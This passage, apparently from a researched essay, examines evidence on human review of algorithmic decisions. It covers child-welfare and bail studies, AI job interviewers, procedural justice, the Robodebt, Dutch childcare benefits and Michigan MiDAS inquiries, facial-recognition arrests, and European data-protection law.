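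The figures show that workers made the tool's effects less unequal, but not how many children the workers kept safe. A smaller gap in investigation rates doesn't necessarily mean the decisions were more accurate. If children in one group were in danger more often, equal investigation rates would leave some of them unprotected.

Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues came closer to measuring the accuracy of workers' decisions because the county's software had miscalculated some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the family's risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

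Allegheny's workers knew what the caller had alleged, so they could notice when a miscalculated score did not fit the allegation. Sele and Chugunova's volunteers, who saw only facts that the model had already used, did not manage this.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool on 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers could see scores only for randomly chosen families. The score, from 1 to 20, reflected the chance that the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years. It drew mainly on the family's history with child services and left out the new allegation. Teams didn't have to consult the score, but did in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

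Children in families with available scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not the method of combining them. The person who led the tool's development also helps lead the wider research programme that includes the trial. The results are encouraging, but an independent team should try to repeat them.

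Teams with the tool investigated no more families than teams without it, and they did not pick high-scoring families more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% otherwise. Teams with a score wrote more in their notes about siblings and custody and, for families with a long record, more about what was new, which may help explain the difference. The score summarised the history, so the team may have had more time to think about the allegation.

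If the county had counted only how often its workers agreed with the score, it would have concluded that the tool made no difference. The admissions experiment could have missed a similar effect. A score may improve or worsen people's decisions by changing how they read a file, even if a slightly higher or lower score would have led them to the same decisions.

The tool may also have corrected a racial bias. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, while with it they investigated both groups at about the same rate. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

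Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the families with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, the teams that saw scores did slightly better than this, though the difference could be chance. Following the scores strictly would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that this would have protected them better. Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the tool together outperformed either alone. The evidence that they outperformed workers alone is good, but the evidence that they outperformed the tool alone is only suggestive.

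### Why overrides help in some offices and harm in others

Colorado's teams knew the current allegation and knew that the score did not include it. The city's bail judges had much less to add, because they generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that already listed the tool's inputs. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. The report also contained some facts the tool had not used, such as signs of mental illness, and the better judges seem to have used these well.

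University advisers often know things that a tool doesn't, such as that a student's grades dropped because her father was ill. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Kara Schechtman and colleagues studied a 2016–2020 trial at Georgia State University that used software to identify students who might need support. They estimated that advisers had plausibly relied on something other than the algorithm in about two-thirds of their interventions. The estimate covers only students who received the assisted advising, so it is better evidence that advisers used their discretion than that using it helped.

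Extra information can also make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who frequently overruled an algorithm's recommendations hired worse employees. Managers usually meet applicants, which gives them information the algorithm lacks, but an impression from an interview, like the professor's tiredness in Meehl's example, is a weaker reason to overrule a prediction than a broken leg.

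Researchers often don't know what a decision-maker had read, so they can't tell whether an override rested on a decisive fact that the tool lacked. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a new randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah, for which the researchers do have all the information that judges had, including the sworn statements police wrote to justify each arrest. They use this information to compare judges alone, judges with the tool, and the tool alone.

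More time per case probably helps too, since caseworkers need time to read the files and find decisive facts. The evidence for this is thin. In Colorado, nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. But teams presumably talked longer because the cases were hard, and nobody randomly gave some teams more time. An office could easily run that experiment.

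Whether people override a recommendation can depend as much on the personal consequences of doing so as on the evidence. Admissions officers could disregard a score without explaining themselves, and no score triggered an automatic rejection. In Kentucky, the recommendation made leniency easier to defend, but the same mechanism can push people towards severity. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed hearings and new arrests changed little. The judges were probably protecting themselves, because voters hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but rarely about a harmless one who stayed in jail.

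When an office makes a score the default, it therefore chooses which mistakes its staff can most easily defend. If wrongly stopping a family's benefit is the worse mistake, the office could let a caseworker continue payments on her own authority but require a supervisor's approval to stop them. Allegheny's experience suggests that staff can still make good overrides when they need approval, though the requirement might prevent some, particularly when the supervisor is busy or dislikes being asked.

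Strict rules may also move discretion elsewhere. Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin observed a large urban police department and a criminal court that had adopted predictive tools. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of their work, staff often resisted the tools, and where the tools became established, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. For example, a prosecutor who can't change a defendant's score may still be able to change the charge used to calculate it. The court's records would then show that the judge followed the tool, and the defendant would have no override to challenge.

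## Surveys and experiments with the people being assessed

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked 19 people in a small British city what they thought of a computer's decisions about fictional people. The decisions were to refuse someone a loan, refuse someone a promotion, charge a driver more for insurance, move a passenger off an overbooked flight and freeze a bank account. The title comes from a participant who objected that one decision ignored a man's actual ability.

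Participants also complained that nobody could negotiate with the computer, that it assessed people by how others had behaved, and that it left out facts that might explain someone's record. These complaints closely resemble philosophical arguments that people are owed individual treatment and a hearing. But one participant thought it fair to refuse a loan when the applicant could learn from the explanation that he would have succeeded if he had asked for less.

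A computer made every decision, and all of them went against the person, so some of the objections might apply equally to decisions by a bank clerk following a rulebook. The participants were also young and well educated, and they were judging other people's cases. Someone who has just lost a promotion may feel differently, and people may not act on their feelings about a decision.

### Why people accept decisions that go against them

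Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people sometimes accept a decision that harms them. They call the subject procedural justice, and the psychologist Tom Tyler's work emphasises four features of a fair procedure:

- **voice**, a chance to give one's side;
- **neutrality**, which means applying the same rules to everyone on the basis of facts;
- **respect** for the person and their rights;
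- **trustworthiness**, the impression that the decision-maker means well and has considered the person's situation.

HMRC did badly on voice in 2025 when it stopped Simon Pilbrow's Child Benefit before asking him where he lived. Software might do well on neutrality if it treats identical files identically. It has no intentions for people to trust, so they have to decide whether to trust the office that uses it.

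In 1975, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people value having a voice in a procedure because it gives them control over the outcome. Allan Lind and Tyler later argued that people also care about what they learn from a procedure about their standing, since an official who listens to them is treating them as people who count.

In 1990, Lind and two colleagues tested these explanations by giving students a work goal. Some students could comment before the researchers set the goal, some could comment only afterwards, and others had no say. Students who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who commented too late to change anything still rated it fairer than did those who had no say, which is hard to explain if people value having a say only for the control it gives them.

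Much of the other evidence comes from surveys, which can't easily show that fair treatment causes acceptance. People who already trust the police may remember officers as more polite. Randomised trials have produced mixed results. In Queensland, drivers thought better of the police when officers at roadside breath tests followed a script based on the four features. A similar approach in Scotland made drivers less satisfied.

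### Reviewers, explanations and appeals

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people value an appeal only because it might reverse a mistake. They showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied each system's features, including the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected, to estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

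| Change to the system | Effect on its chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human makes the decision, with AI help | +27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

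If people value appeals only for the errors they correct, they should value them more when errors are common. Suppose an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections. It then overturns the wrongful rejection of 5 in every 100 qualified applicants when the error rate is 10%, and 15 when the rate is 30%. The choices imply that each percentage point of wrongful rejections was worth about 1.4 points (28.5 ÷ 20), so the appeal should have been worth about 14 points more at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues found no significant change, and their estimate ruled out a change of more than 3 points in either direction.

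Respondents may have valued the appeal as a form of respect, but there are other explanations. The description didn't mention how often appeals succeeded, so respondents may have assumed they rarely do. This can't be the whole explanation, because if appeals reversed only a tenth of errors, those corrections would have been worth about 1.4 points at the lowest error rate and 4.3 at the highest, far less than 15.6. Respondents may also have preferred whichever system had more attractive features, without working out what each would do for them.

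An earlier experiment found less support for human involvement. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about the fairness of loan decisions. Explanations and a chance to contest the decision improved their ratings, but human oversight made no detectable difference. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) warns that human oversight alone may not make people see a system as fairer. The job seekers were considering a human who made the decision, which is a bigger role than overseeing a machine.

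They also saw the systems side by side, which can make people care about differences they would otherwise overlook. Binns and colleagues found in online studies that the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same people saw several styles. A real applicant usually sees one procedure and may never learn what the alternatives were.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues for using AI to write more personal refusal letters, on the grounds that explanations may help people accept refusals. The paper assumes this effect without testing it. An experiment could test it by sending some people a standard refusal and others one specific to their case, then counting how many appealed and how many of those appeals were justified. Fewer appeals would be a poor result if the people who gave up had good cases.

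None of these recent experiments tested a review that could not change the decision. Researchers could tell some applicants that reviewers overturn one rejection in three, and tell others that reviewers overturn one in a hundred. If both groups thought the procedure equally fair, this would be much stronger evidence that people value a review for its own sake.

### Self-presentation under AI assessment

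People may also behave differently when they think software is judging them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants, reported in *AI assessment changes human behavior*. They expected people to present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI, because people tend to believe that an AI rewards this.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and described how they would approach a task. On a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, those who expected an AI assessor averaged 6.00, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a human, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to resemble the US population, the difference was 0.30 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group expecting a human to about its 62nd percentile.

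These participants only imagined applying, but 1,789 others had something to gain. The researchers told them that either an algorithm or a person would decide whether to admit them to a research pool, based on how they ranked eight of their own attributes. People ranked analytical attributes higher when told the algorithm would decide, but the effect was small (r = 0.11). A pilot on the freelancing site Upwork found a similar tendency among 278 applicants for a real job, but the researchers could not assign those applicants strictly at random.

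Participants' beliefs about what AI rewards seem to cause much of the change in how they present themselves. When they had to write why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, they presented themselves much as they would have to a human. Telling them that an AI would assess them first and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

An assessment is valid if it measures what the assessor wants to know. A test of analytical thinking becomes less valid if a high score partly reflects the test-taker's guess about the assessor. In a study that included a group with no assessor, people exaggerated for a human assessor, but less than for an AI. The average was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI.

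Adjusted answers are a problem mainly because people adjust by different amounts. If everyone raised their answers by the same amount, an employer could raise its cut-off and select the same people. But younger people, for example, adjusted more, so an employer could end up favouring them without meaning to.

Goergen and colleagues calculated that with a cut-off of 6 out of 7, 27% of participants would be selected only if an AI assessed them. But they chose the cut-off as an illustration, and some people would probably cross it just because they answered the questions differently on another day. The studies measured how people presented themselves, so they don't show that employers hired worse candidates.

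An applicant who hides her intuition because she thinks an automated assessment will score it poorly may miss out on a job that requires it. If many people do the same, applicants will look more analytical in the employer's data than they are, which is a small version of Hacking's looping effect.

### Job interviews with an AI recruiter

The main evidence that many people accept or even prefer a machine comes from Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with AI interviewers. The recruitment firm, which was hiring in the Philippines, also let a randomly selected fifth of applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer. The AI immediately identified itself as an AI and told applicants that a human would make the hiring decision.

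When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. Convenience was probably a major reason, because the AI could interview them as soon as they received the invitation. The way the firm offered the choice may also have mattered, since the AI telephoned applicants who took too long to choose, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Recruiters asked the people who applied in person, and 69% of them chose the AI. Among survey respondents who were offered a choice and expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer.

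Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. Those who chose the AI may have expected to do better with it or to feel less embarrassed.

The increases in job offers and retention under the AI interviewer were modest in absolute terms. The figures below include everyone the firm assigned to each interviewer, even those who never completed the interview.

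| Outcome per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after a month | 46 | 54 |

In a 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the hired workers were no less productive. The AI covered at least ten of the firm's 14 topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs, so the AI may have given applicants more chance to make their case. But applicants asked the AI fewer questions, so they may have learned less about the job.

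Applicants in the two groups rated the fairness of their interviews about equally. They found the AI less natural, but only about 3% of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination by the interviewer, compared with about 6% of those interviewed by a human. These figures come from a survey that only 14% of those invited completed, and just 22 people in the human group reported discrimination. The figures on jobs are much stronger evidence because they cover everyone. Five percent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it, and another 7% had technical problems.

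Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study. The firm was not involved in the analysis, but a replication by people without ties to the firm would be useful, particularly in a country where applicants have more alternatives.

Letting applicants choose their interviewer can also hurt them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. If a firm notices that weaker applicants tend to choose the AI, it can count that choice against anyone who makes it. In the model, less able applicants then do worse than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random. The firm could avoid this by hiding the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

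Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found much more resistance to a different kind of automated interview. They randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States to different procedures. Requiring applicants to record answers for later assessment reduced the share who continued with their application by 53% compared with having no interview. A live online interview reduced it by 20%, though that estimate is less certain because only 94 people were in the live group.

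The recorded interviews put off many of the best qualified applicants, and women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate experiment with hypothetical job descriptions, people thought recorded interviews were less fair and involved more competition. They seem to object to the format, since a recording offers no conversation whether a person or software scores it.

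Yet the applicants who left may have given up a fairly good assessment. Avery and colleagues had recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the completed interviews, then looked up applicants' careers a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters', and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. A procedure can therefore drive women away even though its scoring favours the women who stay, and an employer that looked only at the shortlist would not see that others had left.

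### What surveys can establish about dignity

Surveys measure perceived fairness, which *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) treats as a subjective judgement that formal measures can't capture. But surveys can also miss unfair treatment, because people can be wronged without realising it. Suppose a screening tool confuses a woman with someone who has a history of unpaid rent, and the letting agent rejects her because of it but tells her that the flat has gone. She might say in a survey that he treated her fairly, although he refused her on false grounds and gave her no chance to correct them. Surveys are particularly likely to miss such cases because many people don't know that a score exists.

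Dignity involves respect, which depends partly on how one person regards another. People can therefore be disrespected without knowing it, though it is hard to see how they could be humiliated without noticing. If a recruiter reads out an applicant's CV to amuse his colleagues, he disrespects her even if she never hears about it. Susienka's complaint about judges who don't bear the moral weight of a sentence also concerns how they regard defendants, so a survey showing that defendants are satisfied wouldn't answer it.

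Surveys can still provide evidence about dignity, because shared customs partly determine what counts as an insult. If most applicants take a one-way recording to mean that the firm won't spend ten minutes on them, the firm can't make it respectful by announcing that it meant no offence. Customs change, so an objection from 2018 may have lost some of its force, and new objections may have appeared.

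Acceptance alone doesn't make a practice legitimate. People who have known only rude officials may be content with very little, a problem Sen and Nussbaum raised about measuring well-being by satisfaction. An applicant who expects a human to discriminate is sensible to choose an AI, but she also has good reason to want better recruiters. The 78% who chose the AI also can't consent on behalf of the other 22%.

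If people feel better after a hearing that can't change anything, as the 1990 experiment on voice suggests, an office could raise its satisfaction ratings by holding sham hearings. A claimant who later learned that nobody had read her letter would have good reason to be angry, and the letter would have been just as useless before she found out. To know whether its reviews are real, an office has to check how often they correct mistakes.

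People's acceptance of an automated assessment counts for more when they understand the procedure and have a reasonable alternative. If well-informed applicants prefer to talk to a machine, banning it to protect their dignity would override their own view of what respects them. A defender of the ban would need to show that the applicants lacked information or alternatives, or that their choice harmed someone else. The applicants in the Philippines knew that they were talking to software and that a human would decide. Their choice is good evidence that people can accept an AI interviewer, but much weaker evidence that they would accept an AI's decision.

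## Inquiries into cases where an output was treated as final

Claimants can rarely find out whether anyone reviewed the output that decided their case. An official inquiry has a better chance, because it can demand internal emails and question officials under oath. Inquiries and court cases have reconstructed how three governments wrongly accused benefit claimants based on automated assessments, and how American police arrested the wrong people after facial recognition searches.

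### Robodebt

Australia calculates many benefits from what a person earns each fortnight, but its tax office supplied only annual totals. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how software in the scheme later known as Robodebt spread each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with the earnings they had reported. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked them to prove that they had reported correctly. If they couldn't, the department demanded money back.

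For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reports no earnings in her 13 fortnights on benefits, but the software applies the average to those fortnights too, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. The tax data is accurate and the division is correct. The calculation is simple enough to do on a pocket calculator, so the complexity of the software doesn't explain why the scheme failed.

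The department had used averaging before Robodebt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the Royal Commission's findings on the scheme, staff had averaged incomes fairly rarely, usually with the person's agreement and alongside evidence that their income was steady. Under Robodebt, the average could establish a debt by itself. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones, and more than 95% were different. Some may have differed by only a few dollars, but the result should have worried anyone planning to demand repayment.

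To disprove a debt, people often needed payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to obtain these documents itself. The department had shifted that work to the people least able to do it. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% never responded, far more than the budget had assumed. The scheme treated them all as having failed to disprove the debt, whether they had something to hide, had moved house or had not understood the letter.

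### How Robodebt survived its checks

The scheme was formally subject to many checks. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be lawful. Officials at Human Services then removed the references to averaging from the proposal, and the version that went to Cabinet stated that the way Human Services assessed income would not change.

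The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. Officials had first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a misleading explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because some of the key admissions couldn't have been used in a criminal court.

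In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on a tribunal, correctly ruled that averaging income could not prove a debt and told the department to use fortnightly pay records. The department didn't appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish rulings of this kind, the department could correct one person's debt and go on averaging everyone else's income.

This supports Huq's argument that individual appeals do little to repair a bad system. Huq would rely on audits or an ombudsman instead, but here the Ombudsman also failed, because he depended on the department to tell him the truth. An auditor who had drawn a random sample of debts and obtained the payslips would have been much harder to mislead.

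Adding a person to the process didn't fix the problem either. In 2017 the responsible minister had staff carry out a manual step before the software averaged anyone's income. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of its debt calculations. Staff could catch some mistakes, but they were applying a rule that had no legal basis.

The scheme ended after two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued the government in 2019. Five days after Masterton filed her case, the department recalculated her debt. The Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaging did not comply with the law, and in November the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone. The Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful later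 that month.

Press reports differ on the sums. The New Daily (2023) says the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the amount recovered at A$1.76 billion, while The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives the same figure for debts the government cancelled or refunded. The larger figure probably includes debts the government demanded but never collected. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring total redress to about A$2.4 billion.

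Money can't repair all of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Most of the blame belongs to law and management. Ministers wanted savings, and the budget included A$4.77 billion of them, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million. Still, the Royal Commission considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm, and this seems right. Averaging by hand would have been just as inaccurate, but the department could not have done it to hundreds of thousands of people so quickly.

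The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One was that the department should not try to recover a debt while the person is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows this. Others were that people should have a clear route to a review wherever government automates decisions, and that government should publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

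### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities' risk classification model had a smaller role than Robodebt's software. It scored applications for childcare benefits and sent the riskiest to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International found that the official was not told why an application had scored highly, so the official had little basis for checking the suspicion. The model also used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authorities' use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined them €2.75 million.

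The law harmed parents most once a check had begun. Parents received the benefit in advance and later had to show that they had paid the childcare provider, including their own contribution. The authorities read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove the full contribution could lose the entire year's benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the state pays 90% and the parent owes €1,200. She has proof of paying only €900 of that. A proportionate rule would recognise €11,700 of costs and reclaim 90% of the missing €300, which is €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule she must repay the full €10,800 benefit, 40 times as much. Even a perfectly unbiased model would have exposed people to this rule, though it might have selected them more fairly.

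Officials also acted without any score. In 2014 a fraud team that suspected one childcare agency stopped the benefits of around 300 families who used it. Many sent in documents and got no useful reply. The authorities could also decide, often without looking closely at the case, that a parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and then refuse her a payment plan.

Parents could appeal, but for years the courts didn't help them. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The facts came out mainly because parents, a lawyer, two members of parliament and several journalists persisted. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee found that ministers, parliament, officials and judges had all contributed, and the government resigned a few weeks later. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People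 and the Law* (2024), warned that it could happen again.

The state promised victims at least €30,000 each. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a final settlement of their losses. Officials made the errors in bulk, but correcting them takes a long time because it means working out what each family would have had if nobody had taken the money.

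### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan's MiDAS system automatically decided whether people had committed fraud as well as whether the state had overpaid them. It looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. According to a federal appeals court in 2019, the system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could find by default that they had committed fraud. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

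The early publicity came from a partial check. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of the findings examined by then were wrong. In the final, larger review, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The reversal rate was much lower where staff had taken part. Six years later, the agency's director, Dale (2023), still cited the 93% figure in a letter in which she blamed an earlier governor for the system.

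A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that in most cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The agency had reasons to prefer this account. If it is right, the software correctly identified many overpayments and the state then inferred dishonesty from them, even though a conflict between two wage records can't show what somebody intended.

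The review also shows why staff involvement helped less than it should have. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals among the first 14,454 staff-assisted cases it reviewed. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. That is about 4,950 wrong or unproven findings, roughly a third of the staff-assisted cases reviewed. An investigator who accepted the average as evidence would tend to agree with the computer even after reading the file carefully.

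Some of these claimants may have been guilty. The agency reversed cases based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers were slow to do so. But the agency should have taken this uncertainty into account before anyone paid a penalty.

The agency stopped making computer-only fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan's Auditor General reported the following year that most calls to its helpline had gone unanswered. By 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants who had also lost homes or gone bankrupt could seek damages from the state. The state settled that year for $20 million. It also hired Deloitte to build a replacement system for $78 million.

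### Arrests after facial recognition matches

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and lists the closest matches. In the Detroit case of Robert Williams, the Michigan State Police searched the database using a blurred image of a shoplifter and found Williams's old driving licence photo. They wrote in their report that the match was an investigative lead and not sufficient grounds for an arrest.

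A detective then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and police arrested him at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so the line-up was not the independent check it appeared to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time and picks an innocent suspect one time in six if that suspect was chosen for reasons other than resemblance. If the suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up, being picked raises it to 83%. But if software chose the suspect for his resemblance, and witnesses would pick him 60% of the time even if he were innocent, being picked raises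 the chance of guilt to only 57%.

Detroit settled with Robert Williams in 2024 for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. The second rule matters more because police already formally treated matches as leads. Other departments have made the same mistake since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, after a match and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

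The software made an error in these cases, whereas Robodebt's arithmetic was correct. But a wrong name on a list of leads harms nobody if a detective checks where the person was. Police had over a year between the theft and Robert Williams's arrest to check where he was.

### Injustice without software

Officials can do the same kind of harm without an automated assessment. Between 2003 and 2008, Mark Ciavarella, a juvenile court judge in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, sent many children to detention for minor offences. He detained one girl for making a web page that mocked her assistant principal. About half of the children had no lawyer, and hearings often took only a few minutes. Ciavarella and another judge had received about $2.8 million from the builder and a co-owner of private detention centres. The state's Supreme Court later threw out thousands of his rulings.

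A human judge, Ciavarella, saw each of those children in person and decided their case. Bribery makes the case unusual, but a state commission found that prosecutors, defence lawyers and probation officers watched his hearings for years and mostly said nothing. An algorithm trained on other Pennsylvania judges' decisions might have shown how extreme his were.

In Britain's Windrush scandal, the Home Office demanded documents covering decades of residence from people who had come legally from the Caribbean and other Commonwealth countries before 1973. Some who couldn't produce them lost jobs, healthcare or their homes, and the government wrongly detained or deported others. An independent review in 2020 blamed the department's policies and its failure to understand the people affected.

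We can't tell from these inquiries how often automated assessments go wrong, or whether software makes such failures more or less common. Governments open inquiries after disasters, so tools that have helped caseworkers for years without trouble don't appear in this record.

The inquiries also can't show what officials would have decided without the software, though Michigan offers a hint. In the year to September 2016, after computer-only fraud findings had ended, judges still changed 41% of the agency's decisions that reached them, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. The agency's ordinary error rate was probably lower, because people appeal the decisions they think are wrong and some of these decisions may have predated the change. But its staff could clearly make many mistakes without MiDAS.

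### Conditions that made errors hard to correct

In all three benefit cases, the state required people to disprove an accusation that it had not proved. This can be reasonable, as when a tax office asks for a receipt that only the taxpayer has. It becomes unfair when the records are years old, when the agency could get them more easily, or when the agency treats silence as an admission. Criminal law puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, but Robert Williams still spent a night in a cell before the prosecution had to prove anything.

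Decision-makers often lacked the time, information or power to depart from the output. Robodebt's managers ignored a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, who repeatedly warned that the process missed relevant information, and they later brought in agency workers to handle the volume. Dutch officials received scores without reasons and believed the law left no room for leniency. Detroit's detectives, however, had enough time and could have ignored the match, so automation bias or simply poor detective work is a likelier explanation.

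People also struggled to reach anyone who could correct the mistake. A helpline isn't enough if nobody answers it or if the person who answers can only read out the balance. Williams did reach a detective who, by his account, said the computer must have got it wrong after Williams held the shoplifter's picture next to his own face. The police still kept him in custody for several more hours.

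## Laws and rulings on the human share in a decision

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to France's data protection act of 1978, which contained one of the first legal limits on automated assessments. Courts could not base a judgement about someone's behaviour even partly on an automated personality profile, but government offices and companies could use one if it wasn't the only basis for their decision.

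Later European law mostly followed the weaker rule for offices and companies. In 1992, while drafting what became the Data Protection Directive, the European Commission warned that results from sophisticated software look objective and beyond dispute. It feared that officials would give them too much weight and abdicate their own responsibility. Psychologists soon described a similar tendency as automation bias. Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions had legal or other significant effects and evaluated such things as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work.

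The word "solely" seemed to exclude from Article 15 the case that worried the Commission, because an official who trusts a computer too much still takes part in the decision. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice read the German version narrowly, holding that a credit score merely prepares a decision if a person still has to make it.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Like the directive, its Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It applies when they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed.

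An organisation that relies on a contract or on the agreement of the person assessed must at least let that person bring in a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards. Under these exceptions, the output stands as the decision until the person objects. The right to contest it helps those who know that software refused them and have the energy to complain, and this limit is part of Huq's case against relying on individual appeals.

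### When a score is itself the decision

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, had to decide whether calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

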